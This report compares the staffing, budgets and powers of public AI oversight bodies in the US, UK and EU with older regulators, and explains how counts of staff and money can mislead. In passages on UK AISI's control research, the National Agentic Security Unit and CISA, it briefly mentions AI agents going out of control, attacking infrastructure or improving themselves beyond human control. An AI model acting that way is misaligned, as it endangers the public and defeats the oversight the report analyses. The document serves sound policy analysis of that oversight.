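# How AI oversight bodies compare in staff, budget and powers with regulators of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and banking

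## What a comparison of regulatory capacity measures

Several governments have set up public bodies to test or regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. These bodies are young and small, and people often judge them against the large agencies that oversee nuclear reactors, aircraft, medicines and banks. The comparison measures regulatory capacity, which is what an oversight body can do given its staff, money, expertise, legal powers and access to the product it oversees.

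*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, November 2026) compares the American AI body with two other agencies. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and writes national safety standards. AI companies, by contrast, agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with CAISSI.

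The budget comparison roughly holds up. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. It also mentions £240 million that the institute got from the British government in 2025. Comparing that sum with one year of American funding would suggest a gap of about thirty to one. The budget figures are raw totals, and the only allowance for scale is a remark that Britain is "far less celebrated for its frontier technologies", which amounts to saying that the country with the smaller industry has the larger testing body. The car comparison has no numbers and concerns what an agency does and what it can make companies do.

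A full comparison needs a count of staff or money, a measure of the industry's size or risk, an established agency to compare with, and a judgment about what the result means. The Associated Press gives a count and names two agencies, but leaves readers to work out most of the rest.

### What the staff are there to do

A public body that oversees a hazardous product does up to four jobs: research and testing, standard-setting, licensing before sale, and supervision afterwards. Agencies combine these jobs differently, so a staff total is hard to interpret without knowing which ones it covers.

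Research and testing means finding out how a product behaves. For AI it mostly takes the form of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says that many existing evaluations concentrate on drawing out a model's capabilities, often as a benchmark score. It argues that governments need more sophisticated evaluations, covering each link in the chain from model to harm, before they can audit companies effectively. AI agents are harder to test because they carry out many steps without human prompting. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. In *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’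 for AI tools*, about a private laboratory that likens its work to car crash testing, Duffy (2026) writes that AI tools have so many uses that ranking their safety will probably be far trickier than judging how a car responds in a crash. An hour of a tester's time may therefore reveal less about a model than about a car.

Standard-setting means writing the requirements a product must meet. NHTSA has done this since February 1967, when it published the first federal motor vehicle safety standard. The law requires each standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms, according to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025).

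Under licensing, a company may not sell a product until the regulator approves it. Medicines regulators work this way, but NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, does not. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA neither approves nor certifies a model before it goes on sale, although its association with crash tests tends to give the impression that it does.

Supervision covers everything after that. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 description of its compliance office, the agency picks vehicles each year, buys them from ordinary dealerships and sends them to independent laboratories under contract. If a vehicle appears to fail, the agency investigates. The manufacturer can examine the vehicle and question the laboratory's staff, an agency engineer analyses the data, and the case can go on to a recall, a public hearing and legal action. The Congressional Research Service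 (2021), which does research for Congress, likewise says that the agency does not approve vehicles in advance but may order a recall. Contractors do all the compliance testing, though the 2013 document does not cover NHTSA's research tests or safety ratings. The agency itself writes the standard, interprets the results and has the power to act on them.

An agency's mix of jobs also affects how its staff should grow with the industry. A licensing office gets more work with every application, and a supervision office with every plant or firm in operation. A team that writes a brake standard needs about as many people whether ten companies make cars or a hundred. Dividing an agency's total staff by the number of companies treats standard-writing as if its workload grew with the number of companies, as inspection work does.

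Private firms may also do part of the work. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues split each of nine regimes for checking high-risk products and systems into three steps: developing the check, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, the public body is heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. A small staff at the radio regulator therefore partly reflects its use of private auditors.

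### Counting staff and money

US agencies report their staff in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so ten people who each work half time count as five FTE, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Workforce Statistics Sources* shows. Under *Estimating Employment Levels and the Employment Summary (Schedule Q)* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), an agency divides the regular hours its employees worked in the fiscal year, including leave but not overtime, by the hours in a full-time year. For fiscal year 2026, a full-time year is 261 eight-hour days, or 2,088 hours.

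Counts of full-time equivalents (FTE) can mislead when agencies are shrinking or sharing work. They are averages over a year, so they lag behind cuts. If an agency with 100 full-time staff loses half of them on 1 April, midway through the American fiscal year (October to September), it will report about 75 FTE for that year, although only 50 people still work there. The counts also include only federal employees, so the contract laboratory workers who crash-test cars for NHTSA add to its spending but not to its staff count. When one agency funds work at another, the agency doing the work counts the staff and the agency paying for it reports the spending. Official tables also list estimates for the current and coming years beside last year's actual figures, so it is easy to copy an estimate by mistake.

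Automation may further weaken the link between staff numbers and output. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* suggests that automated evaluations could hold down a regulator's costs, provided they are good enough. The same FTE count would then represent more testing than it does now.

An agency's "budget" can refer to several sums. Congress controls spending indirectly by granting budget authority, which the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) defines as the legal authority to take on financial obligations that will lead to payments. An obligation is a binding agreement, such as a signed contract, and an outlay is the payment itself. An AI testing body might receive $10 million in budget authority, sign $6 million of contracts and salary commitments, and have paid out $4 million by the end of September. Any of these figures could honestly be reported as its budget for the year.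 Congress can also cut budget authority after granting it. In 2025 it enacted $9.4 billion of these cuts, called rescissions, which the President had proposed. A figure from a President's budget request is even less reliable, since Congress may change it.

Many older regulators get much of their money from user fees, which are charges on the firms they regulate. For example, nuclear plant operators may pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission towards the cost of regulating them, according to *Designing and Implementing Federal User Fees* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. For a companion report, *Federal User Fees* (2015), GAO analysed ten such fees at six agencies, including the federal regulators of nuclear power and medicines and one of the federal bank regulators, and noted that some single fees bring in more than $1 billion a year.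 Fees collected regularly from a whole industry can give an agency a steady income. They can also make the payers appear to have undue influence over the regulator, and in some cases an agency cannot spend the money until Congress appropriates it.

Fees can badly distort a comparison of budgets. When the law credits a fee directly to an agency's spending account, the federal budget subtracts it from the agency's gross budget authority. An agency that spends $100 million and collects $90 million in such fees therefore has a net figure of $10 million, which makes it look no bigger than CAISI. The gross figure is the right one for comparing capacity because it includes the staff paid for by fees.

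A comparison also depends on whether private money is included. The private laboratory that Duffy describes, the Youth AI Safety Institute of the non-profit Common Sense Media, has a starting budget of $20 million a year, funded by the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, Pinterest and several philanthropists. That is twice CAISSI's allocation, though the institute covers only risks to children and teenagers. Leaving it out makes sense when measuring what governments can do, because a non-profit cannot order anyone to hand over a model, but it understates how much independent testing is done.

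### Dividing by the size of the industry

To compare regulators, an analyst has to divide each count, such as staff numbers, by a denominator. This is often the number of supervised units, which are the things a regulator oversees one by one, such as reactors, aircraft designs, drug applications, banks or AI models. Other common denominators are revenue and measures of risk, though risk measures are much harder to obtain.

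The choice of what to measure staff against can affect a comparison more than the number of staff. Suppose two hypothetical agencies have 200 staff each. Agency A oversees 20 large plants in an industry with $100 billion in revenue, while Agency B oversees 200 small firms that together earn $10 billion. Agency A has 10 staff per plant and Agency B has one per firm, but per $1 billion of revenue, Agency A has two staff and Agency B has 20.

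| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (FTE) | 200 | 200 |
| Supervised units | 20 | 200 |
| Staff per unit | 10 | 1 |
| Industry revenue | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Staff per $1 billion of revenue | 2 | 20 |

Agency A can have ten times as many staff per plant as Agency B but a tenth as many per dollar of industry revenue. Both figures are correct, so a writer can choose the one that supports a conclusion they already hold. Staff per plant is the better guide to how closely inspectors can examine each plant, and staff per dollar of revenue to how much the public spends on oversight relative to the size of the industry.

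Stein and colleagues estimated how many people at US public bodies work on each kind of audit, then rescaled the numbers to an industry of $25 billion, their 2024 figure for advanced AI in the United States. By "advanced AI" they mean state-of-the-art general-purpose models, which others call frontier AI. After rescaling, the small group that checks cybersecurity at nuclear plants is larger than the big staff for medical devices. The researchers call their numbers "only a first, simplistic estimate" and concede that the demand for audits need not track an industry's size. The results also depend heavily on the $25 billion figure, because a larger AI industry would raise every scaled number.

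Counting products can make a smaller budget look sufficient. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on requiring official approval for frontier AI, notes that the medical safety work of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers around 30,000 products and 40,000 production and development facilities, and infers that a frontier AI regulator would hardly need a comparable budget. That seems right given how few frontier models exist, but it assumes that one model takes about as much work as one medical product. Stein and colleagues expect some audits to need up to a dozen people to gather evidence on a single threat, and one model can pose several threats.

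### Choosing an agency and reading the gap

Nuclear power, aviation, medicines and banking come up often in this literature. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on managing AI's risks to public safety, cites official pages on airline certification, power plant licensing and drug approval, as well as a study of bank charters. In all four fields, firms need government permission before they may operate or sell.

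Stein and colleagues chose their cases more explicitly. They looked for critical infrastructure sectors with a fast pace of innovation, measured by patents, and scored each case on conditions such as how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much it costs to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information is. Nuclear cybersecurity, aviation and medical products had the highest average scores of the established regimes, and all three fall within the wide range the researchers gave advanced AI. Their financial cases scored much lower, but those cases concern company accounts and securities, not bank supervision. The argument for including banking is that bank supervisors watch a whole firm year after year, while medicines regulators rule on particular products, and an AI regulator might need to do either. The nuclear case is also a loose match for this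 comparison because it leaves out reactor safety, which is most of what people mean by nuclear regulation.

Many people who make these comparisons want to show neglectedness, which is how few resources a problem receives relative to its size, so they can judge where extra resources would help most. A low ratio of staff to industry is some evidence of neglect, but it could also arise because private auditors do the work, because the law gives the public body little to do, or because the older agency it is compared with has more staff than it needs. The last possibility is hard to rule out from staff figures. Stein and colleagues say they describe how the nine regimes operate and do not directly measure whether they are effective, so nobody can tell from their averages how many staff are enough.

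The Associated Press also reports that the government's capacity to check AI systems independently "hasn't kept pace" with what the systems can do. Unlike the comparisons with cars and Britain, this claim is about change over time. Testing it would require CAISSI's staff and budget figures for at least two years, and a measure of how much testing each new generation of models needs. The article gives only one year's budget.

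## The public bodies that assess frontier AI, and their staff and budgets

*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the European think tank CFG, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million for 2024/25, the same as its latest allocation. After inflation, its budget has therefore shrunk slightly, while AI models have become far more capable. Its staff numbers are harder to track because its parent agency's budget doesn't list its headcount separately.

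The table below gives the latest figures for CAISSI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Canada and Singapore are included, with shorter entries, because their governments have at least announced funding amounts.

| Body | Total staff | Technical staff | Public money | Main job |
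|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 250 (August 2025) | Over 100 (June 2026) | £60 million planned for 2026/27, before an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | Testing models and researching safeguards |
| CAISSI (US) | No separate figure | No separate figure | $10 million (fiscal year 2026) | Testing models and developing ways to measure them |
| EU AI Office | Over 140 (mid-2026) | No exact figure; over 40 people in the safety unit (mid-2026) | No yearly figure; €46.5 million to set it up (2024) | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
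| Canada | No figure | No figure | C$50 million over five years (from 2024) | AI safety research |
| Singapore | No figure | No figure | S$50 million set-up grant (2022) | Testing and research |

### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT. The British government set it up in November 2023. Its staff test leading models before and after release, study how to keep AI systems under control, brief officials and fund outside researchers. The institute cannot legally compel anyone to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so its testing depends on the companies' goodwill.

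The AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million per financial year, according to its website in June 2026. In August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Most of the others presumably worked in the policy, operations and strategy teams that the institute describes on its website. If both technical staff figures count the same kinds of job, the number grew by at least about a tenth in under a year.

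The institute's budget pays for more than salaries, including, for example, over £15 million in grants for outside research teams. The institute also has priority access to public supercomputing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. Testing AI models takes a lot of computing power, so this access lets the institute do more without necessarily increasing its budget.

The £66 million looks like the figure for 2025/26. In its research spending plans, DSIT allocates the institute £66 million for that year and £60 million a year for the four years to 2029/30, a 9% cut before inflation. The four years total £240 million, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported as the institute's share of the government's June 2025 spending settlement. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, from October 2026, converts £120 million into $161 million. At that rate,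 £60 million is about $80 million, still about eight times CAISSI's budget.

The institute's budget is due to rise, but the annual increase is unclear. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published a few days before the Budget of 28 October, the government promised an "additional £120 million investment" in the institute without saying how many years it would cover. It did give a period for other items in the package, such as £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's economic effects. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports the same £120 million from the Budget itself, also without a period.

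If DSIT spread the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, UK AISI would get an extra £40 million a year, bringing its annual budget to £100 million. If DSIT spent everything in one year, that year's budget would triple to £180 million. Until the government gives a period, £60 million is the safest annual figure, though it is probably too low for the years ahead. The Budget also included £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control. That unit is separate from UK AISI, so its money isn't part of the institute's total.

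The institute's workload is growing too. On 29 November 2026, its directors sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a letter, which the institute published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In passages quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had come a lot closer in recent months. The quoted passages don't mention the institute's staff or money.

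According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation. Some of the extra £120 million may therefore pay for writing standards and advising foreign governments, so testing may not grow as much as the budget.

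### The American centre

CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it took its present name. Budget documents for 2026 and 2027 refer to it by its earlier name, CAISI.

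The centre's leadership also changed repeatedly in 2026. The Associated Press reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director. Other staff have left too. Budget tables don't show this turnover, but a centre without a permanent head is likely to find it harder to recruit specialists and plan its tests.

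The yearly figure of $10 million comes from Congress. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than twenty other organisations wrote to the House of Representatives to ask for more money for NIST. According to their letter, Congress had set aside $55 million for NIST's AI work, including $10 million for the centre. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists slightly more, with $56 million for its AI work in 2026 and an existing base of $11 million for the centre. Inflation doesn't explain the centre's extra $1 million, because NIST's inflation adjustment for AI was only about 1.7%, which would add less than $0.2 million to $10 million.

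A one-off transfer of $4.3 million that NIST received in 2025 doesn't belong in the centre's annual budget. The money came from the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to federal agencies, and was for modernising NIST's computer systems. NIST doesn't link the transfer to the centre and lists no such transfer for 2026. Including it would raise the centre's total from $11 million to about $15 million.

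For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget. NIST's submission describes an increase of $16 million, from $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from two months later, gives an increase of $17 million, from $11 million to $28 million. The two documents seem to describe the same request measured from different starting points. NIST requested $73 million for all its AI work in 2027, which is $17 million more than the $56 million Congress provided for 2026 and $16 million more than that sum adjusted for inflation.

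Salaries and benefits for the new staff would take about $5 million, just under a third of the increase, and the rest would go on research contracts, equipment, utilities and other costs. About $11 million of the increase is for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million is for research and published evaluations. NIST expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it, rising to twelve and five by 2029. In August 2026, though, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing such reports, according to the Associated Press.

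Congress had not settled the request by June. A House committee's draft spending bill gave NIST's laboratory programmes $725 million, close to the $729 million requested. Gates and Szakal list no House figure for the centre itself, and the Senate had yet to produce its draft or negotiate with the House. In November, the second month of fiscal year 2027, the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. The $27 million and $28 million figures are requests, so a comparison of current capacity should exclude them.

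NIST expected all its AI work to employ 82 full-time equivalents in 2026, up from 67 in 2025. The centre accounts for about a fifth of the money for that work, so if it also had a fifth of the staff, it would employ about 15 people. This is only a rough guess, because the centre may spend more on contractors than the rest of NIST's AI programme does, or borrow staff whom other offices pay. Even the whole programme has fewer people than UK AISI has technical staff.

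An appropriation can also overstate how much money an agency uses in a year. NIST had $51 million for AI in 2025 but committed only $38 million of it to salaries, contracts and other costs. It planned to commit $70 million in 2026, which is more than that year's $56 million and appears to include money left over from 2025. NIST doesn't give the centre's share of these sums. If the centre committed the same proportion of its $10 million in 2025, that would be about $7.5 million.

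### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, which opened in 2024 within the Commission's department for digital policy, is both a regulator and a centre of technical expertise. Transformer counts well over 100 responsibilities for the office, and CFG says it must balance safety against other aims, such as encouraging European companies to adopt AI. Many of its staff therefore do work that has little to do with frontier models.

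In mid-2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. This is the best official figure, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen also said that a majority had technical backgrounds, but it is unclear whether she meant a majority of the office or of the unit.

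Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a smaller number for August, when the office gained its full enforcement powers over general-purpose models. It reports a combined staff of 71 for two units, one for regulation and compliance and another for how the most advanced models handle risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The second is evidently the safety unit. If it still had a little over 40 people, the compliance unit had about 30, and the two made up about half of the office. The Commission expects about 40 more positions across both units during 2027, which would bring them to roughly 110 people if it fills every post and nobody leaves.

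That is far from certain. Transformer reported that in autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Virkkunen's figure of "more than 140" several months later suggests that it fell short, either because it hired too few people or because others left.

Pay is an obvious reason. Recent job adverts offered between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax, while technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn over $1 million a year. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector. Other governments also pay more. NIST budgeted about $144,000 to $169,000 for each of the scientists and engineers it wanted to hire for CAISI, and UK AISI can pay more than ordinary civil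 service salaries.

Pay can't fully explain the AI Office's trouble hiring, because UK AISI recruits well even though, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, it offers less than private companies do. The rules on who can apply probably matter a lot. The Commission requires its staff to be EU citizens and faces informal political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, while UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that there are few European AI specialists to begin with, and that many move to the United States or prefer cities other than Brussels. Hiring also takes months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk (and a donor to Transformer's publisher), said that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. At least two people left the AI Office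 for UK AISI in 2025.

Senior posts at the office stayed empty for a long time. It had no head of its safety unit when CFG wrote in 2024, and it was still looking for one in autumn 2025. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and by August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as chief scientific adviser. That search seems to have taken more than nine months, and possibly as long as twenty.

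The Commission hired 27 technology specialists for the office in two rounds in 2024, and the safety unit attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and UK AISI. The office also gets help from people outside its staff total, with a panel of 60 independent scientists supporting its supervision of models and the EU's cybersecurity agency providing assistance.

The EU AI Office's budget is the least certain of the three. The only total in CFG's survey is €46.5 million, which the Commission moved from existing budgets to set up the office. CFG expected funding to remain stable because the AI Act requires the office's work, but could not say how much there would be. Because it is unclear how long the €46.5 million was meant to last, it can't reliably be divided by the number of staff or compared with one year of CAISSI's funding.

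### Institutes in other countries

Ten other countries have set up bodies like UK AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, but most of these bodies have published little about their resources. Canada allocated C$50 million for its institute over the five years from 2024, an average of C$10 million a year. That is less than CAISSI receives, since a Canadian dollar is worth less than an American one. However, Canada's institute knew its funding for five years, while CAISSI's depends on a decision by Congress every year.

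Singapore's government gave S$50 million, about $37 million, to a research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, in 2022 and later made it the country's AI safety institute. CFG could not establish how much of the grant remained when the centre became the institute. It also found the funding of the Japanese and French bodies unclear, and it left out South Korea because the government there had not yet announced enough detail. These findings date from 2024 and are too incomplete to rank the smaller institutes.

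### Why figures for the same body disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different groups of people. By total staff, UK AISI is about 1.8 times the size of the EU AI Office (250 against 140). UK AISI's technical staff is about 2.5 times the size of the EU safety unit (100 against 40), and about 1.4 times the size of the EU's safety and compliance units combined (100 against 71). The 2.5 ratio is probably the most useful for comparing who can test models, though some of the safety unit's staff are not technical. The compliance staff do legal and supervisory work that UK AISI doesn't do, so they belong in a count of regulators rather than testers.

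The number of posts in a budget can also differ from the number of people employed. NIST's request for 2027 includes 34 new positions but only 25 additional full-time equivalents, because the agency assumed that staggered start dates would reduce the new staff's working time by a quarter in the first year. Neither figure shows how many people the centre would have at the end of the year, which depends on how fast it can hire and how many of its present staff leave. The EU's 40 posts for 2027 should be treated with the same caution, given how its last recruitment drive went.

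Budget comparisons produce the largest errors, because governments like to announce totals. Transformer describes "a large funding gap" between UK AISI, which began with £100 million, and the EU AI Office, with €46.5 million. Both are start-up sums and are a poor guide to what either body spends in a year. CFG's summary table lists UK AISI's funding as £100 million with "funding secured until 2030", which could easily be read as £100 million spread over about six years. That would be roughly £17 million a year, less than a third of the £60 million that DSIT now plans. The survey's text explains that the £100 million was an initial investment and that the government had separately promised to maintain the institute's yearly funding until 2030.

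## AI oversight spread across other agencies

CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office are the most visible AI oversight bodies, but other parts of government do related work. NIST has AI researchers outside CAISI, the US Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, and British cyber security officials are working out how to contain AI agents that go out of control. Leaving these people out understates what a government can do, but counting everyone at every agency with some authority over AI overstates it, often by far more. For example, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, where most staff deal with fires, floods and earthquakes.

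The total therefore depends on which staff and budgets are included. A narrow count covers only the staff who assess frontier models, and their budget. A middle count covers all the staff and money that a government assigns to AI oversight, AI standards or security against AI systems. A broad count covers the entire staff and budget of every regulator or security agency whose remit includes AI products. Each count contains the one before it, so adding the three together would count CAISSI's $10 million three times.

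### The United States

The narrow count is CAISSI's $10 million and perhaps 15 staff, a rough guess based on its share of NIST's AI budget.

The middle count starts with all of NIST's AI work, at $56 million and 82 full-time-equivalent staff for 2026. Both figures include CAISI. NIST puts the centre's share at $11 million, which leaves $45 million for other AI research and standards work.

If Congress grants the administration's 2027 request, the narrow count will more than double and NIST's part of the middle count will grow by 30%.

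Export control is harder to classify as AI oversight. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips American companies may sell abroad, which affects who can build frontier models, but its staff don't test the models. The bureau received $235 million for 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, but that money also pays for controls on many other goods and for investigations of imports. If a tenth of it went to AI, the US middle count would rise from $56 million to about $80 million; if half did, the count would rise to about $174 million. The administration wants to nearly double the bureau's budget in 2027 by adding $215 million, partly for new law enforcement agents who would pursue the theft of American technology. The increase might therefore add few people who understand AI.

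The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure, has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, a loss about four times the size of UK AISI's staff. Most of these people presumably didn't work on AI, so the loss has little bearing on the middle count, but it leaves fewer people to help a power company or hospital if an AI agent attacks its computers.

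CISA's future budget is also unclear. The main budget document for 2027 proposes a cut of $707 million, while the appendix shows one of about $360 million, and MeriTalk found no explanation for the difference. That difference is about 35 times CAISI's annual budget, so an AI oversight total that included all of CISA's budget would consist mostly of CISA's spending.

The same problem arises with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. It can act against an AI company that deceives its customers, but it also handles ordinary fraud and company mergers. Sector regulators also have some authority over AI. The FDA reviews medical devices that use AI, and NHTSA oversees the safety of self-driving cars. Counting these agencies in full would distort a comparison with older industries, because the FDA's staff would be counted as both AI regulators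 and medicines regulators.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, places a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. That office belongs in a middle count for the whole country but not in one for the federal government. The same is true of anyone in California's emergency office who handles AI incidents.

A partial broad count, combining the export bureau's full $235 million and NIST's $56 million, comes to $291 million, about 29 times the narrow count. Adding CISA, the FTC and the sector regulators would bring the total into the billions.

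### The United Kingdom

Britain's narrow count is UK AISI's £60 million a year, or about $80 million, and its more than 100 technical staff.

Most of the other money comes from the October 2026 Budget. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, puts the AI security part of the package at more than £415 million. Adding the £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit, which its list leaves out, brings the total to £455 million.

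| Budget item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £120 million | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats (£100 million); disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65 million) |
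| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in computer systems |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents for cyber defence |

Only the top two items, worth £160 million, are mainly for overseeing AI. The other £295 million, almost two-thirds of the total, is mostly for defences against cyber attacks and disease. AI may well make both threats worse, so the spending could be worthwhile, but a system that detects viruses can't show whether a new model is safe to release. A comparison that includes this money for Britain should also include US spending on CISA and biosecurity programmes.

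None of the five sums has a stated spending period, so they can't go directly into an annual count. If the government spread the £160 million over three years, it would add about £53 million a year to UK AISI's existing £60 million, bringing Britain's middle count to about £113 million ($152 million) a year. Until that money arrives, the count stays at £60 million, which is probably a little low because it leaves out AI specialists at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and at regulators.

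The British money is easy to count twice. Professional Security reports that the Budget also included £154 million to strengthen cyber defences. The Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre together cost £130 million, so the £154 million may be the same money plus £24 million for other projects. At least another £210 million supports a plan to protect public services from cyber attacks of all kinds, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. The unit leading that work and UK AISI are both part of DSIT, which took over the government's cyber directorate from the Cabinet Office in June 2025. Anyone who adds figures for these units to the department's total will therefore count both teams twice.

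HM Treasury says that the biosecurity laboratory will get up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These credits aren't public money and the laboratory can't use them to pay inspectors, so they should also be counted separately. The government plans to have private firms check AI systems, but techUK notes that the plan has no dedicated funding.

A broad count comes to £665 million, adding the £455 million from the Budget to the £210 million for public-sector cyber security and assuming they don't overlap. Including regulators would make the total much larger, though AI is a small part of each one's work. Ofcom oversees online platforms, some of which offer AI tools, but it also regulates broadcasting, telephone networks and the post. The data-protection regulator can investigate how AI companies use personal information, and regulators of medicines and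 finance deal with AI in their own industries.

| Count | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $10 million a year; perhaps 15 staff | £60 million a year (about $80 million); over 100 technical staff |
| Middle | $56 million a year, plus an unknown share of export control and cyber security | £60 million a year now; about £113 million if the new money covers three years |
| Broad | Over $291 million a year, before CISA, the FTC and sector regulators | Over £665 million across unstated periods, before Ofcom and other regulators |

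Britain's lead over the United States falls from about eight to one on the narrow count to 1.4 to one on the middle count. It disappears if a tenth of the American export bureau's budget is spent on AI. The narrow count is still the right one for judging who can test a frontier model, because chip export officers can't do that work. The middle count gives a better idea of a government's total effort. The broad count helps little with either.

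### National authorities under the EU's AI Act

In the EU, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while member states enforce most of the rules on other AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that each country must name at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority chooses the independent bodies that check high-risk AI systems before sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems afterwards, and can demand documents, evaluate them and impose fines.

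EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their AI authorities. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. The contact point is the country's market surveillance authority, so the list is a reasonable sign of which countries were ready, though a government may have chosen an authority that wasn't yet listed. The list doesn't cover funding, and a country can name an existing regulator without giving it more money or staff, so the list doesn't show how many countries have a working AI regulator.

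The delay may matter less than it seems, because countries that were late now have more time to recruit before most of the work begins. New amendments have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

National authorities don't supervise frontier models, so they add nothing to the EU's narrow count. Any staff they assign to the AI Act belong in the middle count. These 27 small teams may not enforce the law equally well, and a company could face experienced inspectors in one country and almost nobody in another. To help, the Act lets national authorities ask the AI Office's scientific panel for advice. It also set up a board where one representative from each country shares expertise, though Marcelin notes that the board can only advise and coordinate.

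The Commission's original proposal for the amendments, from November 2025, went further by giving the AI Office supervision of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and of systems whose provider had also built the underlying model. This would mean that 27 countries don't each have to hire experts on the same few products, but it would add work for an office that already struggles to recruit.

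### Whether scattered staff can replace one team

Ten officials spread across ten agencies are less able to test frontier models than ten people in one team, although a middle count treats the two groups as equal. Testing a model for a single threat can take a whole team, and officials who each know a little about AI can't replace that team from separate offices. Each agency would also need its own agreement with the AI company, secure computers and enough computing power to run the tests, which a single team would have to arrange only once.

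Staff spread across agencies are better at work that depends on knowing an industry. An official at a medicines regulator is more likely than a frontier model tester to know how a tired doctor uses a diagnostic tool and when its mistakes could hurt a patient. Ten such officials could be more useful than ten extra testers if they can get technical help when they need it.

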